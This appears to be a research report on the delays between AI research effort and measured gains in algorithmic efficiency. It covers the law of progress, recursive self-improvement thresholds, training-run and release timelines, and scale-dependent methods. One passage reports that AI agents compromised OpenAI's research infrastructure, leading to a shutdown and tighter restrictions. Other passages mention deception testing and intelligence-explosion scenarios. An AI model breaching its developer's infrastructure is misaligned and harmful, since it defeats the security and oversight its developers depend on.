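# Time Lags Between AI Research and Measured Efficiency Gains

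## Research effort, efficiency and the delay between them

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to train an AI model to a given level of performance. It has risen quickly, which economists attribute to research. Companies hire scientists and run experiments, the scientists find better methods and better data, and later models need less computation for the same result. But a new method has to go through trials, a large training run and a product launch before anyone outside the company can measure how much computation it saved. The standard equation for this kind of progress leaves out that delay, which matters both for interpreting past data and for forecasting what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves.

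### Measuring efficiency and effort

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency, or A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so if the same performance takes half the compute, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its loss is a score for how badly it predicts text, and better methods cut the training time needed to reach that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose 700-fold. At a steady rate, that is about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months (own calculation).

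The estimated rate depends on what is measured. The GPT-2 figure tracks a single, low level of performance and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The essay counts all stages of training, and its best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho also thinks that better training data accounts for much of the gain, so the word "algorithmic" is too narrow. Using a single number for A also assumes that a method saves the same fraction of compute in small training runs as in large ones, but some of the most important methods do not.

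Research effort, or I, is harder to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the field and reports that economists usually count researchers or research spending. The paper itself uses whatever data each case offers. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, it uses the number of tests developers ran each day, and for computer vision, the number of people who had written relevant papers. The choice matters, since a narrow count (people who work on chess engines) can grow much faster than a broad one (people who work on any game-playing program) simply because it starts from a lower base.

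Counting staff at AI companies also leaves out compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which a headcount would not show. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into one measure of effort. This measure's growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. For example, if a developer spends a third of its budget on staff, whose number grows 30% a year, and two thirds on compute, which grows 60% a year, its effort grows 50% a year.

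The case for weighting inputs by spending depends on elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute gives 0.6% more effective research, the elasticity is 0.6. A company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity, so the budget shares show how much each input contributes. If the company misjudges what an input is worth, the shares reflect its beliefs rather than the inputs' actual contributions.

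### The law of progress

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, crops, medicine and software:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, which is the gain per unit of time, dA/dt, divided by the current level, A. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace and depends on the units. I^λ is the contribution of current effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of progress from one percent more effort at a given moment. Doubling effort doubles the rate if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same machines. The term A^(−β) represents the growing difficulty of the problem. If β (beta) is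 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the rate of further progress from the same effort. A negative β would mean that discoveries make the next ones easier.

So long as β is positive, then, constant effort gives slowing progress, and a constant growth rate takes ever more effort. The ratio r = λ/β, the return to research, expresses the balance between the two forces. It has a convenient property under steady growth, when efficiency grows at a constant rate g_A and effort at a constant rate g_I. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and an exponent multiplies a growth rate, so the proof takes two lines:

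1. The left side of the law is constant, so A^(−β) I^λ is constant too and its growth rate is zero: −β g_A + λ g_I = 0.
2. Rearranging, λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

If efficiency grows 60% a year while effort grows 40%, r is 1.5. When effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as effort itself, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples each time cumulative effort doubles.

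The ratio is convenient because it requires only two growth rates, not separate values of λ and β. In steady growth, those values can't be estimated separately anyway, because if A and I both rise along smooth exponential curves, many pairs of λ and β fit equally well and only their ratio is recoverable. Erdil and colleagues show that in the US economy, productivity and the number of researchers have moved together so closely that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. When growth isn't steady, dividing the growth rates can give a very inaccurate estimate. For Stockfish, it gives 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues obtained by fitting the law to the full history.

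### Why r = 1 is the threshold

In the equation so far, effort comes from outside. The picture changes if AI systems supply it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency here means the amount of research that a given amount of computation yields, so effort is the stock of compute, c, multiplied by A. Putting I = cA into the law gives

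(dA/dt)/A = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort, which multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress harder, which divides the rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has called the accelerating and decelerating outcomes "foom" and "fizzle".

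In the accelerating case, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r is 2. If the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. The tenth takes sixteen days, and the whole infinite series takes about 3.4 years (own calculation). No real system could complete infinitely many doublings, so the law must fail at some point.

The threshold depends on several simplifications. Holding compute constant is cautious, since more chips would add to research effort. Treating thinking as the only input is less cautious, because research also needs experiments. If better software does not greatly reduce the resources those experiments need, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. The loop also depends on efficiency in running AI researchers, while most data concern efficiency in training models.

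Cunningham and colleagues deal with the mismatch by splitting the loop into three links: efficiency raises a model's capabilities, capabilities raise research effort, and effort raises efficiency. Progress accelerates without outside help if r, multiplied by the elasticities of the other two links, exceeds 1. Using a rough value of 1 for r, they calculate that reaching this threshold would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Even at face value, this is about 9% per point over the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so the loop was below the threshold on average over that period. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, though, and the result depends on the assumed value of r. Forethought,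 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), read the empirical evidence as showing that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, so a moderate error in r can reverse the conclusion about whether progress will accelerate.

### One method, from idea to benchmark score

In the law of progress, the growth rate of efficiency on a given day depends on research effort that same day. Efficiency accumulates, so a surge in effort takes time to produce a large gain, but the gain starts immediately. In Erdil and colleagues' solution to the equation, an hour of research from yesterday counts as much toward today's efficiency as an equal hour from five years ago. Neither they nor Cunningham and colleagues include a delay between research and its first effect.

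Suppose that in March 2024 a researcher thinks of a better rule for choosing which documents a model sees late in training. Her team tests it on small models until August, when the results look good enough to bring to the people planning the company's next large model. Training for that model starts in November and ends in February 2025. The company's staff begin using the model in March, the company releases it in June, and an independent tester publishes its benchmark scores in August. Real methods vary widely in how long each step takes.

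The production lag, L, is the time from research effort to its use in a working model inside the developer. It is twelve months for the work of March 2024 and seven for the last small experiments, in August 2024. Even a single method has a range of production lags, because the team worked on it over several months. The measurement lag, M, is the time from use inside the developer to appearance in the data available to an outside analyst, here the five months from March to August 2025. How much of M becomes an error in the timeline depends on how the analyst dates the model. Epoch AI notes that the datasets behind most efficiency estimates record a model's release date, so this model would be dated June 2025. The two further months of testing delay the analyst's data but don't change that date.

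If each kind of delay has a fixed length, the smallest change to the law is to replace I(t), current effort, with I(t − L), effort L months ago, and to treat the efficiency that the analyst observes at time t as the developer's actual efficiency at t − M. In this example, a gain that enters the data in August 2025 can then come from work done as early as March 2024, seventeen months before. An analyst who uses the ordinary law pairs that gain with the effort of August 2025, which is about 2.7 times the effort of March 2024 if effort doubles every year (own calculation).

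It is less clear whether such a large error in the level of effort also distorts the estimate of r, because the steady-growth ratio depends only on growth rates. The following sections examine how ignoring the delay affects estimates of r, and how the delay affects a fast loop, in which each improvement must wait for production before it can contribute to the next. The measurement lag doesn't affect the loop, since a developer can use a model for research before outsiders have seen it, but the production lag does. In the accelerating example above, the tenth doubling took sixteen days, while the imaginary method needed a year to get from an idea into a working model.

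## How long each stage takes

AI companies rarely publish when a method moved from one stage to the next, so the evidence comes from training-run lengths, the dates of papers and model releases, and remarks by executives. This evidence is good for the training run, patchy for the months after it, and thin for the research before it.

### From an idea to a fixed recipe

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps for getting an idea into a model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge its effect, build software to try it at scale, catch bugs, and put the winning ideas into a core model's training run. OpenAI gives no durations for these steps, but warns that a failure in any one can delay the whole process.

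A single small experiment is quick. According to Epoch AI's data on training times, Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in three and a half days in 2017. In 2022, one of the test models for FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer, took a week to train. Most of the wait at this stage probably comes from writing and debugging code, queuing for chips, and starting over when a result disappoints. Researchers can test unrelated ideas at the same time, but they have to test successive versions of one idea in order, because each version depends on how the last one turned out.

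A count of experiments gives little information about delay, because a team that runs twice as many experiments at once may wait just as long for each result. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data that go back to January 2025, but it also notes that its supply of compute grew a great deal over the same period.

Developers repeat a successful small-model test on a series of larger models, because some savings shrink as models grow and others appear only at large scale. The largest test takes most of the time. Suppose the planned training run will take 90 days on a company's whole cluster, and the team may use a tenth of the chips for testing. A test with 0.1% of the run's compute takes about 22 hours, one with 1% takes nine days, and one with 10% takes 90 days, as long as the run itself (own calculation). With more chips, the team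 could train all three models at once, but it would then use a lot of compute on methods that the smallest test would have ruled out. It could also skip the largest test and extrapolate from the smaller ones, at the risk that the full run saves less than predicted.

Before a large training run starts, the team fixes the network's design, the data and their order, and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model after each batch of text). Changing the network's design halfway through usually means starting again, so a new design that misses the deadline has to wait for the next run. If methods become ready at random times, the average wait is half the interval between runs. Meta published its largest Llama models in February 2023, July 2023 and July 2024. If the deadlines were spaced like the releases, the average wait was two and a half months in the first, five-month interval and six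 months in the second, twelve-month interval (own calculation).

Developers can adopt some methods without waiting for the next pretraining run. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as the code it replaces, only faster, so engineers can add it to a run that has already started. Developers can also apply new methods for post-training, the training that follows pretraining, to a model they already have.

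A method that avoids the queue can still take a long time. Reasoning models are language models that learn, mostly in post-training, to work through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company first saw results in mid-2023 that made it confident it could scale up this kind of training. OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, about fourteen months later, on September 12, 2024. It may have spent part of that time waiting for a better model to build on, since The Decoder reports that its first reasoning models were built on GPT-4o, which came out only in May 2024. The Decoder also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as the result of two years of research.

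Both figures run until the public release, so they include later stages. Pachocki counts from the first convincing result rather than the first idea, so fourteen months underestimates the full delay. Executives chose to talk about both cases after a large program had succeeded, and a small change to the data or the optimizer could take far less time.

### The training run

Training runs are the best-documented stage. Six of the models in Epoch AI's data took at least 10^25 operations to train, and each run lasted about three months: 89 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 90 for Grok 3, 92 for Nemotron-4 340B, 95 for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 104 for Mistral Large. The median is 93.5 days (own calculation). Grok 3 used about 32 times as much compute as Mistral Large in less time, so its developer, xAI, must have used far more compute per day.

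Earlier training runs were shorter. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, and Google's PaLM took 64 days in 2022. Based on 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). The six largest models show no such growth between March 2023 and February 2025, but the sample is small and the data include no later model of that size.

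There is also an economic reason for run length to stop growing. A run locks in the methods and chips available when it starts, while a developer who waits gets better ones. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g per year. If it starts d years before the deadline, it gets d years of computing, but each day's work is worth less by a factor of e^(−gd) than it would be with the methods and chips of the final day. The total is proportional to

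d e^(−gd)

The derivative is e^(−gd)(1 − gd), which is zero at the best run length, d = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are threefold a year for algorithmic progress and 1.35-fold a year for the amount of computing a dollar buys. These give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and d = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (own calculation). Epoch AI's median is also 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. If the trend continues, Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

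The limit on the length of a training run falls as research speeds up. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, the best length falls to 4.6 months (own calculation). That is somewhat too short, because Ho's figure includes gains in post-training, which a developer can still adopt after pretraining begins. Still, a developer has good reason to shorten its runs when methods improve faster, so this part of the production lag isn't constant.

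A pretraining method that has just passed its last test waits an average of two and a half to six months for a training run. With a three-month run, the trained base model is ready about six to nine months after the test (own calculation). Research on the next model and some of the safety testing take place during this time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes policies under which developers test models during training and before and after deployment.

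### Post-training, safety tests and release

After pretraining, a developer trains the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests, and then tests it. For GPT-4 this took about seven months. According to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, training ended in August 2022, and the release followed in March 2023. Including the 95-day pretraining run, GPT-4's pretraining recipe was about ten months old at release (own calculation).

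Other cases suggest that seven months was relatively long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released one version of that model in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and Amodei didn't specify which he meant. The gap between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine if he meant the October one. Epoch AI puts the usual delay between the end of training and the public announcement at "weeks or months".

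Safety tests by outsiders explain little of this delay. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the periods of access that developers and testers have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for much of the work. METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, the longest documented period among recent models. Many developers disclose no duration, so these cases may not be typical.

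Outside tests can also overlap with the developer's own work. OpenAI gave testers snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, while training and safety work continued. Other developers seem to choose a release date first and fit the tests into the days before it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If developers followed it, testing would take about a month, unless they gave outsiders earlier versions.

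Security problems can add to the delay. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed further restrictions on one model, Astra. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Astra's progress slowed, which lengthened the production lag L in the law of progress, but total research effort I hardly changed, so the delay would not appear in data on effort.

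### Models that stay inside the company

The production lag ends when the developer starts using a model, and companies seldom publish that date. Staff can start using a model well before its release, although they may have to wait for approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment.

The measurement lag, which begins with that internal use, sometimes never ends. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and said that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8%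 for the older Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). The test is an imperfect measure of overall progress, since the older Mythos model beat the newer one, but Model 2's lead over both is large.

By November the gap had apparently widened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In one public piece of evidence, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Staff at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

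Mills doesn't give the gap in months, and a difference in capability can't be converted directly into months. If progress speeds up, a company can keep releasing models three months after it starts using them internally while the capability gap between its internal and public models grows. Three months of progress raises efficiency by 26% if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, and by 78% if it grows tenfold a year (own calculation).

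Unreleased models also make any average of past measurement lags too short. An analyst can calculate the lag only for released models, and the longest delays belong to models that haven't come out yet or never will. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning the analyst knows only that the lag is longer than the time that has passed so far. A method first used in Model 2 may still reach the public in a later model, and its gain will then enter the data under the later model's release date.

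### Benchmark scores and datasets

Testers with early access can benchmark a model before its release. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. Testers without early access can start only on release day, and the time they need depends on the benchmark's length and their computing budget. Reports about internal models are also delayed. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to July 15.

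An efficiency gain can take years to appear in a dataset. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained many image-recognition networks designed after AlexNet (2012), mostly from public re-implementations, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. No such series existed before 2020, so the gains of the early 2010s were more than five years old when they first appeared in one.

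That delay did not distort the timeline, because Hernandez and Brown plotted each network at its original date. But their retraining may have caused a different timing error. For every network except AlexNet, they replaced the usual schedule for adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training step) with a smoother one, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold. If the original developers had not used such a schedule, the older networks' results include a later improvement in training, and the chart shows that gain earlier than anyone obtained it.

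### Nine methods, from paper to large model

Another way to estimate the delay is to follow individual methods rather than separate stages. For each method, the table measures the time from the paper that introduced it in roughly its present form to the first language model known to have used it with at least as much training compute as GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations. The dates are those of the papers and model reports, and the lags in the last column are this report's own calculations, rounded to whole months. "Attention" is the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others.

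| Method | What it does | First paper | First known large model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Use only part of the network for each word | January 2017 | GLaM, December 2021 | 59 |
| SwiGLU | Replaces a standard component in each layer with a more effective one | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the positions of words as rotations | April 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 12 |
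| Chinchilla scaling | Balances model size against the amount of training text | March 2022 | Chinchilla, March 2022 | 0 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less movement of data in memory | May 2022 | LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 9 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares stored attention data between parts of a layer | May 2023 | Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | 2 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 |
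| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses stored attention data | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 |
| Muon | Adjusts a model's weights more evenly than older optimizers | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 |

The median lag is eight months, and the range is zero to 59 months. Two slow cases, mixture-of-experts layers and SwiGLU, raise the mean to almost 14 months. Two methods have a lag of zero because a developer announced each one together with a large model that already used it. Without these two methods, the median is nine months.

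These lags depend heavily on where the count starts and stops. Google's GShard, a translation model with mixture-of-experts layers, came out in June 2020 but used too little compute to meet the threshold. Counting it would cut the lag for that method from 59 months to 41. Starting the count in 1991, when researchers proposed mixtures of experts, would instead lengthen the lag to 30 years. The entry for FlashAttention also relies on a loose definition of use, since LLaMA-65B used only one part of the method.

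The fixed threshold explains part of the apparent speedup in adoption in the table, where no method from 2023 or later took more than eight months. Training with as much compute as GPT-3 was rare in 2020. By February 2025, Grok 3 had used more than a thousand times as much, and many developers could afford a run of GPT-3's size. A new method now has many more chances to pass the threshold, often in a model far from the frontier. The recent methods would have longer lags if the threshold rose with the largest runs.

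FlashAttention saves time rather than arithmetic operations, so it doesn't raise efficiency A as the law of progress defines it. Grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention mainly reduce the memory needed to run a finished model and do little to cut training compute. These three methods are therefore better evidence of how fast developers adopt a proven idea than of when A rose.

### Selection bias in the observed lags

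All nine methods succeeded. A table of adoptions can't include the many published proposals that no large model ever used, so eight months is too optimistic as an estimate of how soon a new idea will matter. The omission matters less for the law of progress, because a failed method adds nothing to efficiency and there is no gain whose timing matters. The effort spent on it still counts as part of I, and the failure is reflected in a lower θ, the constant for the overall pace of progress.

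Recent lags also look shorter than they are because methods that have not yet reached a large model are left out. Suppose half of all successful methods take six months to reach one and half take three years, for an average of 21 months. Among methods published in the past two years, a table would include only the fast half, and the average would appear to be six months (own calculation). Muon, from December 2024, could show a lag of at most two years by the end of 2026. A method from the same month with a five-year lag, like that of mixture-of-experts layers, would be missing from the table. This is another reason to doubt that adoption has become so much faster.

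Secrecy has the opposite effect, making the observed lag too long. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omits the model's architecture and training methods, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 used SwiGLU or a mixture of experts. Most of the recent entries in the table come from Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) because those companies published their models' weights and described their methods in some detail. When a closed developer was the first to use a method, the date in the table is later than the true one. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens, so it is unclear whether secrecy or the missing slow methods has the larger effect on the median.

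Each method also counts equally, however much compute it saves. For estimating the return to research, a better average would weight each lag by the size of the gain, so that a method that halves the compute needed would count far more than one that cuts it by 2%. If the largest gains are also the slowest to arrive, perhaps because they require new software or much larger models, the unweighted average understates how long the typical gain takes.

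### Use before publication

A lag counted from the first paper can be negative. Chinchilla scaling has a lag of zero in the table because DeepMind announced the method and the model together. But DeepMind had to train the model before it could report the results, so it was using the method before publishing it. DeepSeek did the same with multi-head latent attention.

Google researchers published their paper on grouped-query attention on May 22, 2023, and Meta released Llama 2-70B, which used the method, on July 18. Epoch AI lists Meta's training run as 72 days long. Even if Meta had finished training on the day of release, leaving no time for safety tests, the run would have begun by May 7, fifteen days before the paper came out (own calculation). Unless Meta changed the network partway through, it had settled on the design before Google published, either through its own research or because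 it had heard of Google's. At least three of the nine lags are negative when measured from the paper to the start of the training run.

Reasoning models had a much larger negative lag. OpenAI had convincing results in mid-2023 and released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model was one of the first detailed public recipes for a model of similar strength. Measured from that paper, the lag is minus four months to o1-preview's release and about minus eighteen months to OpenAI's first internal results. Companies have little commercial reason to explain a method while it still gives them an advantage, so publication dates may be most misleading for the most valuable methods.

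The production lag L can't be negative, because it is measured from the research, not the paper. But when research is secret, outsiders may not learn the starting date for years, if ever. The date for OpenAI's reasoning work comes from Pachocki's essay, which appeared three years after the results it describes.

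## Gains that arrive only as compute grows

Some methods save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. A developer can put such a method into its next model within months and still wait years, until it trains larger models, to get most of the benefit. Neither the production lag nor the measurement lag includes this wait, because the method is already in use and already reflected in the data.

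### A worked example

If a model trained with a new method on C operations performs as well as an older kind of model trained on four times as many, the method's saving at C is fourfold. A scale-dependent innovation is one whose saving grows with C. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts layers. They cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25. If the saving follows a power law between those points, it equals

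1.1 × (C / 10^20)^0.112

and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 1.29 (own calculation).

To date the gain, we also need a growth rate for compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compute for frontier models grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, compute takes eight years to rise from 10^20 to 10^25. Suppose a developer finds the method in year 0, uses it in every model from then on, and discovers nothing else. The table gives the saving in each year (own calculation). The fourth column uses logarithms, so that equal percentage gains count equally.

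| Year | Operations in the largest run | Saving if compute grows | Share of the eight-year gain so far | Saving if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.10 | 7% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1.29 | 19% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1.52 | 30% | 1.10 |
| 3 | 7.5 × 10^21 | 1.79 | 42% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 2.10 | 53% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.46 | 65% | 1.10 |
| 6 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 2.90 | 77% | 1.10 |
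| 7 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3.40 | 88% | 1.10 |
| 8 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.00 | 100% | 1.10 |

Only 7% of the gain arrives in the year of the research, and almost 12% arrives in each of the next eight years, for an average delay of 4.2 years. Economists call such a schedule a lag distribution, which gives the share of a piece of research's total effect that arrives after each length of time. This one ends in year 8 only because the example stops at 10^25 operations. The same gain would take almost 17 years if compute only doubled each year, and 93% of it would never arrive if compute stayed fixed.

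An analyst who applied the law of progress to the third column would see efficiency rise by about 18% a year for eight years and attribute that growth to the research effort of those years. But in this example, nobody discovered anything after year 0.

The delay appears only in efficiency measured at the frontier. At a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-2's loss, the method's saving does not depend on the size of frontier models, so the whole gain arrives at once. Larger frontier runs therefore did not directly raise the 700-fold figure for GPT-2, though they may have helped researchers find the methods behind it.

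Testing on small models can also delay the discovery that a method is useful. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. Other methods lose value with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations that look good in small models fail in large ones.

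### Evidence from old and new language models

An earlier study estimated that training efficiency for language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the known improvements seemed too small to account for that increase. To measure those improvements, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable weights), replaced one component with an older version, and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

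Most of the savings were modest. SwiGLU saved a factor of 1.17 and rotary embeddings a factor of 1.44, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicted a combined saving of a factor of 3.55, but when the team reverted all four at once, the factor was only 1.33. The team suggests that swapping single components exaggerates how much each has improved, just as a Model T engine might do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

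The team then trained models of several sizes to see whether savings changed with scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before the transformer. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Two models reach the same loss when

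a × C_T^(−0.093) = b × C_L^(−0.067)

where C_T and C_L are the compute for the transformer and the LSTM, and a and b are constants. Solving for C_L and dividing by C_T shows that the transformer's saving grows in proportion to C_T^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute (own calculation). This roughly matches the measured savings, which were 7.9-fold at 10^15 operations and about 20-fold at 10^16. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later changes to its design saved about the same fraction at every scale in the experiments.

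The other large scale-dependent gain came from Chinchilla scaling. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models rather than more text. The Chinchilla rule increases model size and the amount of text at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the loss formula in the Chinchilla paper is correct and derived an equation for how much more compute a developer needs when following the older advice. By that equation, the older advice requires 1.2 times as much compute for a run of 10^20 operations, 3.4 times at 10^22 and 7.3 times at 10^23 (own calculation). The two rules nearly coincide at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, so the older advice wasted little compute until runs became much larger.

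In the revised version of the paper, the measured improvements together raised efficiency 3,360-fold by 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7, which together account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total in the first version was 6,930-fold.

Progress looks much slower at a fixed, small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to compare efficiency gains at the growing frontier with gains at fixed compute from 2017 to 2025. At the frontier, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months, and almost all of that gain came from the transformer.

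These results suggest that a large part of the measured progress after 2017 was a delayed gain from research done in 2017 or earlier. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, an unchanged transformer would have increased its advantage over the LSTM another 28-fold between 2017 and 2023 (own calculation). The size of the delayed gain depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer each year with more compute. The model's efficiency appears to grow by more than 60% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary transformer, because they assume its saving over the ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

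### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and the frontier estimates extend their curves by roughly five orders of magnitude, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs.

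The constant twofold saving assumed for mixture-of-experts layers is probably too low. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20, with both savings still rising. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that estimates are low because many comparisons don't tune each model separately, even though a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one need very different amounts of text for the same compute. If the higher figures are right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of the progress than the paper found.

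Better data could reduce the share of gains that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes small training runs that combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The comparison began with GPT-2, already a transformer, so it left out the switch to transformers, the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. According to the article, the runs were probably too small to show many scale-dependent improvements. It also suggests that careful selection of text may matter less for large models. If so, growth in compute would raise the return on old architecture research and lower the return on old data research.

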